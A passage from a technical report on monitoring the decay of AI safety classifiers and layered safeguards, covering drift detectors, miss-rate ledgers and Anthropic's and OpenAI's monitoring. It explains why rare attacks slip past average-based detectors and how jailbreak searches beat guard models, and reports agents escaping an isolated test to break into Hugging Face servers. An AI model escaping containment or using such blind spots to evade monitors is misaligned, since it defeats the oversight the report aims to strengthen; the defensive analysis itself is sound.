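Leong's main experiment tested the KS detector on four safety classifiers: DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, two small models, and Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, which are about 100 times larger. Each stream began with 500 harmless requests, followed by 300 of a new kind. There were five kinds:

- harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased
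- harmful prompts in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English
- long texts with a harmful passage inside
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with text from an automatic attack program

With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, this made 800 combinations, or cells. A cell counted as a success only if the detector raised its first alarm after the change and stayed quiet on a separate harmless stream. The detector succeeded in 694 cells, or 86.8%. The mean delay was 39.7 requests with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

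The detector eventually raised an alarm in every stream that changed. All 106 failures were due to false alarms. 68 cells had an alarm before the change and 45 had one on the harmless stream, with 7 cells counted in both groups. The table gives the mean delay, in requests, for the successful cells.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Attack text | False alarms |
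|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

Attack text took the longest to detect with DeBERTa but the least time with Llama Guard, so a delay measured on one classifier may not apply to another.

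Some of the test data had flaws. Leong's software cut every text to 1,000 characters, so two thirds of the long texts lost their harmful passage, and in those texts the detector was reacting to the harmless text around it. In the samples Leong checked, about 14–20% of the paraphrases and 20–30% of the Singlish prompts were refusals by the model meant to rewrite them. The harmless streams also overlapped with the data used to set the thresholds, so the false alarm rates may look too low.

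### What an alarm means

A more basic limit, which Leong stresses, is that an alarm shows a change in the distribution of scores, not a loss of accuracy. The streams switch from harmless requests to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that worked perfectly and gave every harmful request a high score would quickly set off the alarm. The detector would stay quiet if the classifier failed completely and scored the harmful requests like harmless ones.

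An increase in abuse, a form of prior shift, can cause an alarm even if the miss rate hasn't changed. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) presents a detector for prior shift.

Changes in harmless traffic can also set off alarms. Leong tested the DeBERTa detector on 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mostly because of creative writing. After Leong reset the threshold using a representative sample of the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. CUSUM had a false alarm rate of 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not find out why.

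Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *McUDI*, reduced irrelevant alarms by running the KS test only on the features that mattered most to the model. They tested this on models that predict disk and computing job failures. Retraining only after an alarm worked about as well as retraining on a schedule, and needed 260,000 fewer labels for disks and 30,000 fewer for jobs. A safeguard's operator could similarly focus on scores near the decision threshold, since a harmless request whose score moves from 0.01 to 0.03 still passes.

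### Estimating accuracy without labels

A different approach is to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose Average Thresholded Confidence. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses, so a harm score of 0.03 means 97% confidence that the request is harmless. The method has three steps:

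1. Measure the error rate on old labelled items, say 50 errors in 1,000.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 50 of the 1,000 items fall below, say 82%.
3. Count how many new items fall below 82%. If 90 of 1,000 do, the estimated error rate is 9%.

In tests on images and text, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different error rates. Suppose the number of requests scoring 0.4 doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, and 100 of the original 1,000 were harmful. If the extra requests all come from nurses, the classifier still misses 100 harmful requests at that score, but if they all come from abusers, it misses 1,100, even though the scores are identical in both cases.

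Every method therefore relies on an assumption about the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods assume P(*y* | *x*) stays the same, which is false after a policy change. When the assumption fails, the estimates may be too optimistic. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), confidence-based methods tended to underestimate the error rate after a shift. A method that compared the overall mix of the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data did better.

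Accuracy also hardly reflects the miss rate when harm is rare. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that corrects the confidence for each class separately so it can estimate recall. MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks, but all its tests used images.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the first one makes large errors. They then track the share of new items with a high predicted error, using the time-uniform bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas applied to labelled data. The second model can be useful even when it predicts the size of errors poorly. In tests on subjects such as house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in error but still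 picked out 40% to 90% of the high-error items. The limit on false alarms holds only if the share of items the second model wrongly picks out doesn't grow after deployment. The second model is also trained on past errors, so it may miss new kinds.

### Reweighting old labels

After an alarm, a team might try to adapt the classifier's decisions using labels it already has. Conformal prediction gives each item a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. To aim for sets that contain the true label 90% of the time, the operator takes these steps:

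1. For each old labelled item, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
2. Find a cutoff that is at least as high as about 90% of these values.
3. For a new item, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cutoff.

If the set contains both "harmless" and "harmful", or neither, the system can send the item to a reviewer. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label, can fall below 90% when traffic changes, because the old items no longer represent the new ones.

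Weighted conformal prediction tries to restore coverage by giving more weight to old items that resemble current traffic. The ideal weight is the density ratio:

*w*(*x*) = P_new(*x*) / P_old(*x*)

Leong estimated it by training a simple classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones. An old item gets a high weight if the classifier assigns it a high probability of being new.

This failed for three of the four safety classifiers. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and with only a few hundred items, a simple classifier can nearly always separate old from new perfectly. It then gives every old item a near-zero probability of being new, so every weight falls to the minimum, which Leong had set at 0.1. Because the weights are all equal, the reweighting has almost no effect, and the system produces no error message.

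A check on the effective sample size would reveal the collapse:

ESS = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

For 300 old items with equal weights, the effective sample size (ESS) is 300. An ESS that high after a large shift suggests that the weights have collapsed to the same value.

Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard, compared with 89% before the shift, and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, compared with 91.5% before the shift. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed with 128.

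The recovered coverage may be less useful than it appears. A system can reach 100% coverage by including both labels in every set, which would send all traffic to reviewers. Leong didn't measure how often the sets contained both. The labels also changed along with the wording, because all the old items were harmless and all the new ones were harmful.

### Separating harmless shifts from harmful ones

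Prinster and colleagues combine reweighting with martingales in a system called WATCH, which runs two martingales. One tracks only the inputs and needs no labels. The main one tracks the model's errors, so it needs true labels. When the input martingale detects a shift, the main one starts reweighting old data to match the new inputs.

If the main martingale then raises no alarm, the system could adapt to the shift. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the main one raises an alarm, the correct labels for the same inputs have probably changed, as happens after a policy change.

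On survey data about medical spending, WATCH avoided an unnecessary alarm that an ordinary martingale raised after a harmless shift. It also detected harmful shifts after 116 records on average, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, when both had a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. When the researchers instead set the average time between false alarms at 20,000 records, the delays were 102 and 111 records. None of the tested models was a safeguard. A team that applied WATCH to a safety classifier's embeddings would also need to check for collapsed weights, because WATCH estimates density ratios in a similar way.

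Without labels, only the input martingale can run. It is a test of exchangeability, and *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that such tests can raise an alarm when scores have changed but the model's misses haven't.

### Attacks too rare to move an average

The opposite problem is more dangerous. The classifier in the hypothetical service misses 60 of 1,200 harmful requests a month. Suppose a new attack adds another 1,200 harmful requests, 0.01% of traffic, and the classifier scores them all as safe. It now misses 1,260 of 2,400, so its miss rate jumps from 5% to 52.5%. The detectors in this section would show almost nothing:

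- **KS test:** The attack can change *D* by at most 0.0001. Even with a perfectly known reference, a single test would need about (1.36/0.0001)² ≈ 185 million scores to distinguish this from chance. That is more than 15 months of traffic.
- **MMD:** If a new group makes up a share ε of traffic, MMD² is ε² times what it would be if all traffic came from that group. Here that is a factor of one in 100 million.
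- **Martingale on scores:** The attacks rank like ordinary harmless requests, so the gambler makes no profit from them.
- **Label-free accuracy estimate:** If each attack has a harm score of 0.001, the 1,200 attacks add only 1.2 to the expected number of misses.

An attack share of 0.01% is also 400 times smaller than the smallest share in Leong's CUSUM simulation. Shorter windows don't help, because 99% of 100-request windows would contain no attack.

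Much larger attacks can also go undetected when their scores look safe. Leong tested the KS detector on 22 prompts that had got past DeBERTa. Applied to DeBERTa's scores, the detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Applied to Llama Guard's scores, it missed the change in only 26, because Llama Guard rated most of the same prompts as dangerous. These figures illustrate the problem, but 22 prompts are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

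### Getting a second opinion

A second classifier can help because it checks each request separately, so ordinary traffic doesn't hide an attack. In Leong's tests, disagreement between DeBERTa and Text-Moderation exposed 46 of the 49 attacks that DeBERTa had missed, and adding Llama Guard exposed two more. But the attacks targeted only DeBERTa, and Leong found that a second classifier gave less protection when the attacker had full access to both models.

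The difficulty is that most disagreements would be over harmless requests. GPT-4o mini caught 41 of the 49 prompts but also flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. If the hypothetical service sent it every request, it would flag about 84,000 harmless requests a month and about 1,050 of the 1,260 misses. Checking every request would cost about $400 a month at the prices and prompt lengths in Leong's tests.

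The total number of disagreements would still be a poor alarm, because the new attack would add about 1,000 to the monthly count, and so would a rise in the rate of harmless disagreements from 0.70% to 0.71%. Reviewing a random sample of disagreements works much better. In a sample of 1,000, a reviewer would expect to find about 12 missed attacks, compared with fewer than one before the new attack began. In 1,000 random passed requests, the reviewer would expect to find only 0.1 missed attacks.

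The second classifier can drift too. Like any other reviewer, it needs regular checks on a fixed set of labelled items, as *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends.

Readings of a classifier's internal state can also reveal attacks that don't show up in its score, but averaging them again dilutes the signal from a rare attack. Sandoval and Topcu's detector, which counts the requests that a probe flags as misclassified, caught all ten simulated attack campaigns, but typically only once the attack made up 11.5% of traffic. For an attack that makes up 0.01% of traffic, the probe would be more useful for choosing individual requests to review.

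## Keeping accounts for each layer

Most services use several layers, so how much harm reaches users depends on how the layers perform together. A team can keep a ledger, a table that records how well each layer works on the traffic it receives. The team can use the ledger to calculate how much harm gets past the whole system and to work out which layer to repair when that amount rises.

### What the ledger records

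Here is a ledger for a hypothetical service with two layers. Either layer can block an item, so a harmful request succeeds only if it gets past both.

| | Request classifier | Reply filter |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 90% |
| Conditional miss rate | 10% | 37% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Harmful test items | 1,200 | 120 |
| Harmless test items | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Test date | 1 October | 1 October |
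| Guarded model | Version 4 | Version 4 |
| Policy | Version 7 | Version 7 |

A layer's conditional miss rate is its miss rate on the harmful items that earlier layers let through. To measure it, the team sent 1,200 seeded attacks through the system. The request classifier missed 120, and the reply filter missed 44 of those 120, so the reply filter's conditional miss rate was 37%.

Only a tenth of the attacks reached the reply filter, so its miss rate is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 46%. The more attacks the early layers stop, the more seeds the team needs to test the later ones.

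The team can get coverage from its logs without labelling anything, by counting how many items each layer inspected.

The version numbers show when an entry is out of date. A new policy changes which items count as misses. A new guarded model can change the miss rate even of a filter that reads only text, because different models give harmful replies to different prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 replies from seven models. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one model, and 3.5% of those drew one from all seven. A filter tested on one model's harmful replies may therefore have to catch quite different ones after the model is updated.

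The ledger should also have a separate entry, with its own miss rate, for each kind of attack tested. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. It blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a machine-generated string, but none of 100 attacks written in fluent sentences.

### Coverage

A layer can't catch what it doesn't inspect. If it has coverage *c* and misses a share *m* of the harmful items it inspects, the share of harm that gets through is:

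(1 − *c*) + *c* × *m* = 1 − *c* × (1 − *m*)

A layer with 90% coverage and 99% recall lets through 1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 10.9% of harmful items, although it misses only 1% of those it checks. Perfect recall would reduce the total only to 10%, whereas raising coverage to 95% would reduce it to about 6%.

When any layer can block an item, the system's miss rate is the product of these terms:

system miss rate = [1 − *c*₁(1 − *m*₁)] × [1 − *c*₂(1 − *m*₂)] × …

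Here each *m* is a conditional miss rate. For the service in the ledger, the request classifier's miss rate is 0.10 and the reply filter's is 1 − 0.90 × 0.63 = 0.433, so the system misses about 4.3% of harmful requests.

The formula requires each layer's coverage of harmful items, which may be lower than its coverage of all traffic. Suppose a layer with 99% recall inspects 90% of traffic, but attackers have found the unprotected route and send half of their harmful requests through it. The layer then misses 1 − 0.50 × 0.99 = 50.5% of the harmful requests.

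In July 2026, agents running on a research model escaped their isolated environment during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in that test. Coverage was therefore zero, and better monitors would have made no difference.

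### Layers that escalate

In a cascade, the arithmetic is different, because the system acts only if the last layer agrees. A harmful item gets through if any layer clears it, so the recalls multiply:

system recall = *c* × (1 − *m*₁) × (1 − *m*₂) × …

If four layers each recognise 95% of the harmful items they receive, the cascade catches 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of them. Adding a layer to a cascade reduces false alarms but adds another chance to miss a harmful item, while adding a blocking layer reduces misses but adds another chance of a false alarm. The ledger should therefore record what each layer can do with an item, especially in mixed designs like the Gemini cascade, where the probe decides clear-cut cases itself.

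### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose two blocking layers each miss 10% of harmful requests when a team tests them separately. If their misses were independent, both layers would miss 10% × 10% = 1% of requests. But an attack that gets past one layer is often more likely to get past the other. For two layers that inspect the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula:

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

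Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same items. With a correlation of 0.3, both layers miss 3.7% of harmful requests (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037), nearly four times as many as with independent misses. Of the requests that get past one layer, 37% also get past the other, so a reply filter with a 10% miss rate on its own can have a conditional miss rate of 37% in the ledger.

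The extra layer is still useful, since it cuts misses from 10% to 3.7%. In a cascade where both layers have to flag an item, correlated misses reduce the number of harmful items that get through. Independent misses would let 19% through, while a correlation of 0.3 would let 16.3% through, because more of the misses fall on the same items.

Misses can be correlated even if the layers have nothing in common. Suppose one attack in ten is hard to detect, and each layer misses 59% of the hard attacks and 4.5% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 10% overall. Even if the layers miss independently within each group, both miss 0.1 × 0.59² + 0.9 × 0.045² ≈ 3.7% of all attacks.

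### Do real safeguards miss the same attacks?

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small language model from 2023 with weak safety training. They used a program that repeatedly varies an attack prompt and keeps the most promising versions. The program had information about which safeguards were in place. They ran it against each safeguard separately and then against them together, using 100 harmful requests and three runs.

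| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best single layer, excluding the guard model | 65% |
| Six layers without the guard model, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| The same six layers, tested together | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven layers, tested together | 2% |

The guard model, a language model trained to classify harmful text, provided nearly all the protection. To predict how the other six layers would perform together, the researchers counted the requests for which the attack had beaten every one of them in separate tests. From this count, they predicted that the attack success rate would be 17 percentage points lower with all six layers than with the best single layer. It was actually 7 points lower. The researchers also tested four pairs of layers, and none did better than its stronger layer alone.

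Multiplying the six layers' separate attack success rates would have predicted a combined rate of about 14%. Most of the error in that prediction comes from counting the same refusals repeatedly, because each layer's rate already reflects the 26% of attacks that Vicuna resisted without any safeguards.

The overlap between layers doesn't prove that they share a weakness, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. When the researchers ran the same attack twice with no safeguards, the correlation between the two sets of successes was 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Adjusting for how easy each request is to get answered removed 71% of the correlation among pairs without the guard model. On Llama-2, a model with stronger safety training, it removed only 34%, although attacks succeeded too rarely there for precise estimates.

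A team that measures correlation therefore needs a comparison with no safeguards. In another result, the text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 on a shared set of 800 attack prompts, but only because neither blocked anything. A team without the comparison could easily misread that result.

The guard model's 3% also depended on the attack. When another language model wrote and revised the attack prompts, 19% of attacks got past the guard model, even though this attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget. The models in this study are old and small, so its percentages don't apply to current services. The gap between separate and combined tests is more useful, because it appeared in all five combinations where the data could show a difference.

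False positives were also hard to predict. When the layers were tested one at a time on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, at least one layer caused a refusal on 60 of the prompts. The full system refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had caused the model to refuse. Two of the layers change the instructions or the prompt that the model receives, so combining them can cause refusals that neither causes alone. A team with layers like these has to measure the false positive rate of the whole system.

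*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) suggests one reason guard models might share blind spots. It examined two datasets used to train guard models to judge replies. When a reply to a harmful prompt contained a refusal, it was almost always labeled "unharmful". A guard model trained on such data can learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety, even though a reply can contain both a refusal and harmful content. Two such models could make the same mistake even if different companies built them.

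Guard models may also inherit faults from the chat models they are built from. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), two guard models sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them. The researchers suspect this came from the models' original training as assistants. An attack that works on one guard model can also work on others. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that one set of attack prompts got past four guard classifiers about 82% of the time on average.

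Layers that inspect different things may overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe and two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack Anthropic's safeguards. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data.

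### The attribution trap

A layer's conditional miss rate can rise because an earlier layer has improved. Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks a month, 800 easy to detect and 200 hard. Layer two catches 95% of the easy attacks that reach it and 40% of the hard ones. The team then upgrades only layer one.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Easy attacks that layer one passes | 400 | 40 |
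| Hard attacks that layer one passes | 150 | 150 |
| Attacks that layer two catches | 380 + 60 = 440 | 38 + 60 = 98 |
| Attacks that both layers miss | 110 | 92 |
| Layer two's recall | 80% | 52% |

After layer one is upgraded, layer two's recall falls from 80% to 52%, even though layer two hasn't changed and fewer attacks get through the system. Layer one now stops most of the easy attacks, so most of those that reach layer two are hard to detect. A team that looked only at layer two's entry might spend months trying to repair a layer that works as well as before.

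The reverse is worse, because layer two can seem to improve while more attacks get through. If layer one broke and passed all 800 easy attacks along with the 150 hard ones, layer two would catch 820 of the 950 and its recall would rise to 86%, but the number of attacks that got through would rise from 110 to 130.

The team can avoid this mistake by recording layer two's recall separately for easy and hard attacks. Those figures stay at 95% and 40% throughout. This requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on either layer, such as how often an attack works on the model without any safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed used this measure in their adjustment.

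Another solution is to send a fixed set of attacks directly to layer two. If the set had the same mix as the traffic, layer two would catch 760 easy attacks and 80 hard ones, or 84%, both before and after the upgrade. A fall in this figure would mean layer two itself had changed. The ledger still needs the conditional rate, because only that rate can go into the formula for the whole system.

When layer one blocks a request before the model replies, layer two, the reply filter, has no reply to check. OpenAI notes that safeguards that block actions limit what a company can learn about how its models would behave without them. To test the reply filter on these requests, the team has to let the model answer them in an isolated copy of the service.

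A layer with low conditional recall can still be useful. After the upgrade, layer two catches only 52% of the attacks it receives, but without it, 190 attacks would get through instead of 92.

### Updating an entry

Old tests gradually become less relevant, but discarding them leaves less data. A compromise is to give them less weight:

miss rate = Σ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ*n*ₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the number of misses in period *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of harmful test items and *w*ₖ is the weight. Suppose a layer missed 5 of 250 items last quarter and 4 of 50 this quarter. If last quarter's results get half weight, the estimate is:

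(0.5 × 5 + 4) / (0.5 × 250 + 50) = 6.5/175 ≈ 3.7%

With equal weights, the estimate would be 9/300 = 3.0%. The new data alone gives 8%, but with a 95% interval from about 2% to 19%.

If the error ceiling were 5%, the choice of weight would determine whether the layer appeared to meet it. The discounted estimate is below the ceiling, but the miss rate may have risen. If it hadn't changed, at least four of the nine misses would fall among the 50 new items only about 5% of the time. A sensible response is to run more tests now, before relying on any of the three estimates.

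Halving the weight every quarter also limits how much evidence an entry can accumulate. With 250 tests a quarter, the weighted total never exceeds 500 tests. The estimate lags behind sudden changes. If the miss rate jumped from 2% to 8% and the number of tests stayed the same, the ledger would show about 5% after one quarter and 6.5% after two.

Discounting old results therefore suits gradual drift. After a known change, such as a new policy or a retrained classifier, those results may describe a component that no longer exists. The team can give them zero weight until a regression test shows that the change made little difference.

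### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published many of the figures a ledger would need for its cascade, Constitutional Classifiers++, which looks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

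The weighting makes it harder to account for each layer separately. The probe determines which exchanges reach the classifier and also contributes more than half of the final score, so an operator who retrained it would have to retest both stages.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which it processed live traffic and logged its decisions without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the classifier would examine about 55,000 of every million exchanges and the system would refuse about 500.

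The 0.05% is only close to a false positive rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which would include harmful ones. In the hypothetical service with 12 million requests a month, a 0.05% refusal rate would mean 6,000 refusals. If 1,140 of the refused requests were harmful, the false positive rate would be about 0.04%.

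A shadow deployment also can't show how attackers would respond. Since the new system wasn't blocking anyone in December, nobody had a reason to change their prompts to get around it.

Anthropic tested the system's defenses by having people try to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

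That is about 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, where testers found 13 in 695,000. But the new rate is based on a single discovery. At the old rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably more robust, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

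The vulnerability rate also counts methods of attack rather than individual attacks, and someone who finds a method can use it thousands of times. An operator therefore can't treat it as a miss rate or put it into the formula for the system's miss rate.

### OpenAI's four-layer monitoring

OpenAI published an account of its monitoring for AI agents on 29 October 2026. The system looks for behaviour such as deception and unauthorised actions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four layers, which OpenAI numbers from zero:

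- **Layer 0:** Probes read the model's activations. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
- **Layer 1:** A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- **Layer 2:** An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's earlier transcripts and run code in an isolated environment.
- **Layer 3:** For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcripts with network logs and other telemetry, which are records that computer systems produce automatically. It then decides whether to alert a person.

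OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. This barely improves recall. If the probes caught 80% of misbehaviour, the random sample would raise the share reaching layer 1 to only 81%. The sample is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss. According to Diario TI, OpenAI uses it because the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

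Training runs for the most advanced models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to layer 1. This uses more computing power but removes one stage that could miss misbehaviour. If each layer recognised 95% of the misbehaviour it received, three layers in sequence would catch 86% of all misbehaviour, and four would catch 81%.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to cover every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company also monitors its frontier models in most external settings. This external monitoring covers tool-using requests through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces but not another, and it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers.

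METR estimated that before this expansion, OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If misbehaviour had been spread evenly over that traffic, even a perfect monitor with that coverage would have missed 6% to 25% of the misbehaviour.

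Human response also has a coverage figure, the share of the week when staff can respond to an alert. Because of false alarms, OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for alerts from frontier training. Alerts from most other work reach staff only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex traffic. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week, so staff might not deal with a problem until Monday even if an automated layer catches it on Friday evening.

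To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence that the new system would catch the same incident, but weak evidence that it would catch others, because OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to that incident. Even if the incident were a random example, one success in one test would be consistent with a recall as low as 5%.

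In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The case shows that the alert chain can work quickly, but it doesn't help estimate recall, because OpenAI might not know about similar incidents that its monitors missed.

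OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. A ledger for this kind of monitor should therefore record both the model and the version of its instructions.

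The dates also matter because the system has changed quickly, and a miss rate from August might not apply to the October system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the August version. Probes inspected every token the models generated, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes. By the end of October, some of the most sensitive work skipped the probes, and high-priority alerts typically arrived within 15 minutes.

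OpenAI leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a training sample triggers a monitor for misalignment, which may slow the monitors' decay. It does so because lowering the reward whenever the model's reasoning revealed misconduct could teach the model to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it, which would raise the monitors' miss rate.

### Which entries the companies publish

Neither company publishes enough for an outsider to calculate its system's miss rate.

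| Ledger entry | Constitutional Classifiers++ | OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The probe screens all exchanges | Given by type of work, without a percentage |
| Conditional miss rates | Not published for live traffic | Not published |
| False positive rate | At most about 0.05% for the whole system | No rate, but too many false alarms for round-the-clock paging on most work |
| Test date | December 2025 for live traffic | Replay reported in October 2026 |
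| Sample size | 198,000 attack attempts, but no count of live exchanges | One replayed incident, and no totals for other tests |
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Groups of models, by capability |
| Policy | Subject area, without a version number | Types of misbehaviour, without a version number |

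## Estimating expected service lifetime

A ledger shows whether a component is fit for service today. To plan its replacement, the team also needs to estimate when it will stop being fit. The simplest estimate is the point where the decay curve crosses the error ceiling. Reliability engineers define the lifetimes of physical products the same way. *Reliability Modeling of Single-Sided Aluminized Polyimide Films during Storage* (2026), for example, treats a heat-control film as failed once one of its measured properties exceeds a set limit.

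### From a decay curve to a date

The frozen detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* had a miss rate that rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Suppose its error ceiling had been 2%. If the miss rate rose in a straight line, it crossed the ceiling after:

*T* = 9 × (2 − 0.2) / (5.5 − 0.2) ≈ 3.1 months

If it instead grew exponentially, by about 45% every month, it crossed the ceiling after:

*T* = 9 × ln(2/0.2) / ln(5.5/0.2) ≈ 6.3 months

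The estimate depends on the ceiling as well as on the shape of the curve:

| Error ceiling | Crossing time, straight line | Crossing time, exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 2% | 3.1 months | 6.3 months |
| 4% | 6.5 months | 8.1 months |

Both curves start at 0.2% and end at 5.5%, so the two measurements can't show which is right. A third measurement halfway through, at four and a half months, would help. The miss rate would then be 2.85% on the straight line and 1.05% on the exponential curve. In a test with 360 harmful items, that is about ten misses compared with four, which is usually enough to tell the curves apart if the items are independent.

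The average miss rate gives another clue. Over the whole period it was 4.2%, whereas a straight line would average 2.85% and exponential growth 1.6%. The miss rate may therefore have risen early and then levelled off. This curve, for example, matches the average as well as both endpoints:

miss rate after *t* months = 0.2% + 5.3% × (*t*/9)^0.325

It crosses the 2% ceiling after only ten days. But the 4.2% figure is uncertain by two percentage points either way, so it is good evidence against exponential growth, though it doesn't rule out linear growth.

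The word "exponential" can also cause confusion, because exponential decay in recall is fastest at the beginning, while exponential growth in misses is fastest at the end. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) assumes that a model's quality decays exponentially, and uses this to work out how long an insurance contract for the model should last. If the detector's recall had decayed this way from 99.8% to 94.5%, its miss rate would have reached 2% after 3.0 months, almost the same as on the straight line.

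Small samples add further uncertainty. The 5.5% figure represents about 20 missed jailbreaks, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 3.5% to 8.5%. Linear extrapolation from that range puts the crossing between two and five months.

A team with monthly measurements should fit a curve to all of them instead of waiting for the first month above the ceiling. If the true miss rate were 1.5%, a test with 360 items would give a result above the 2% ceiling about 18% of the time. With monthly tests, a false crossing would probably occur before the real one.

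### Adding sudden failures

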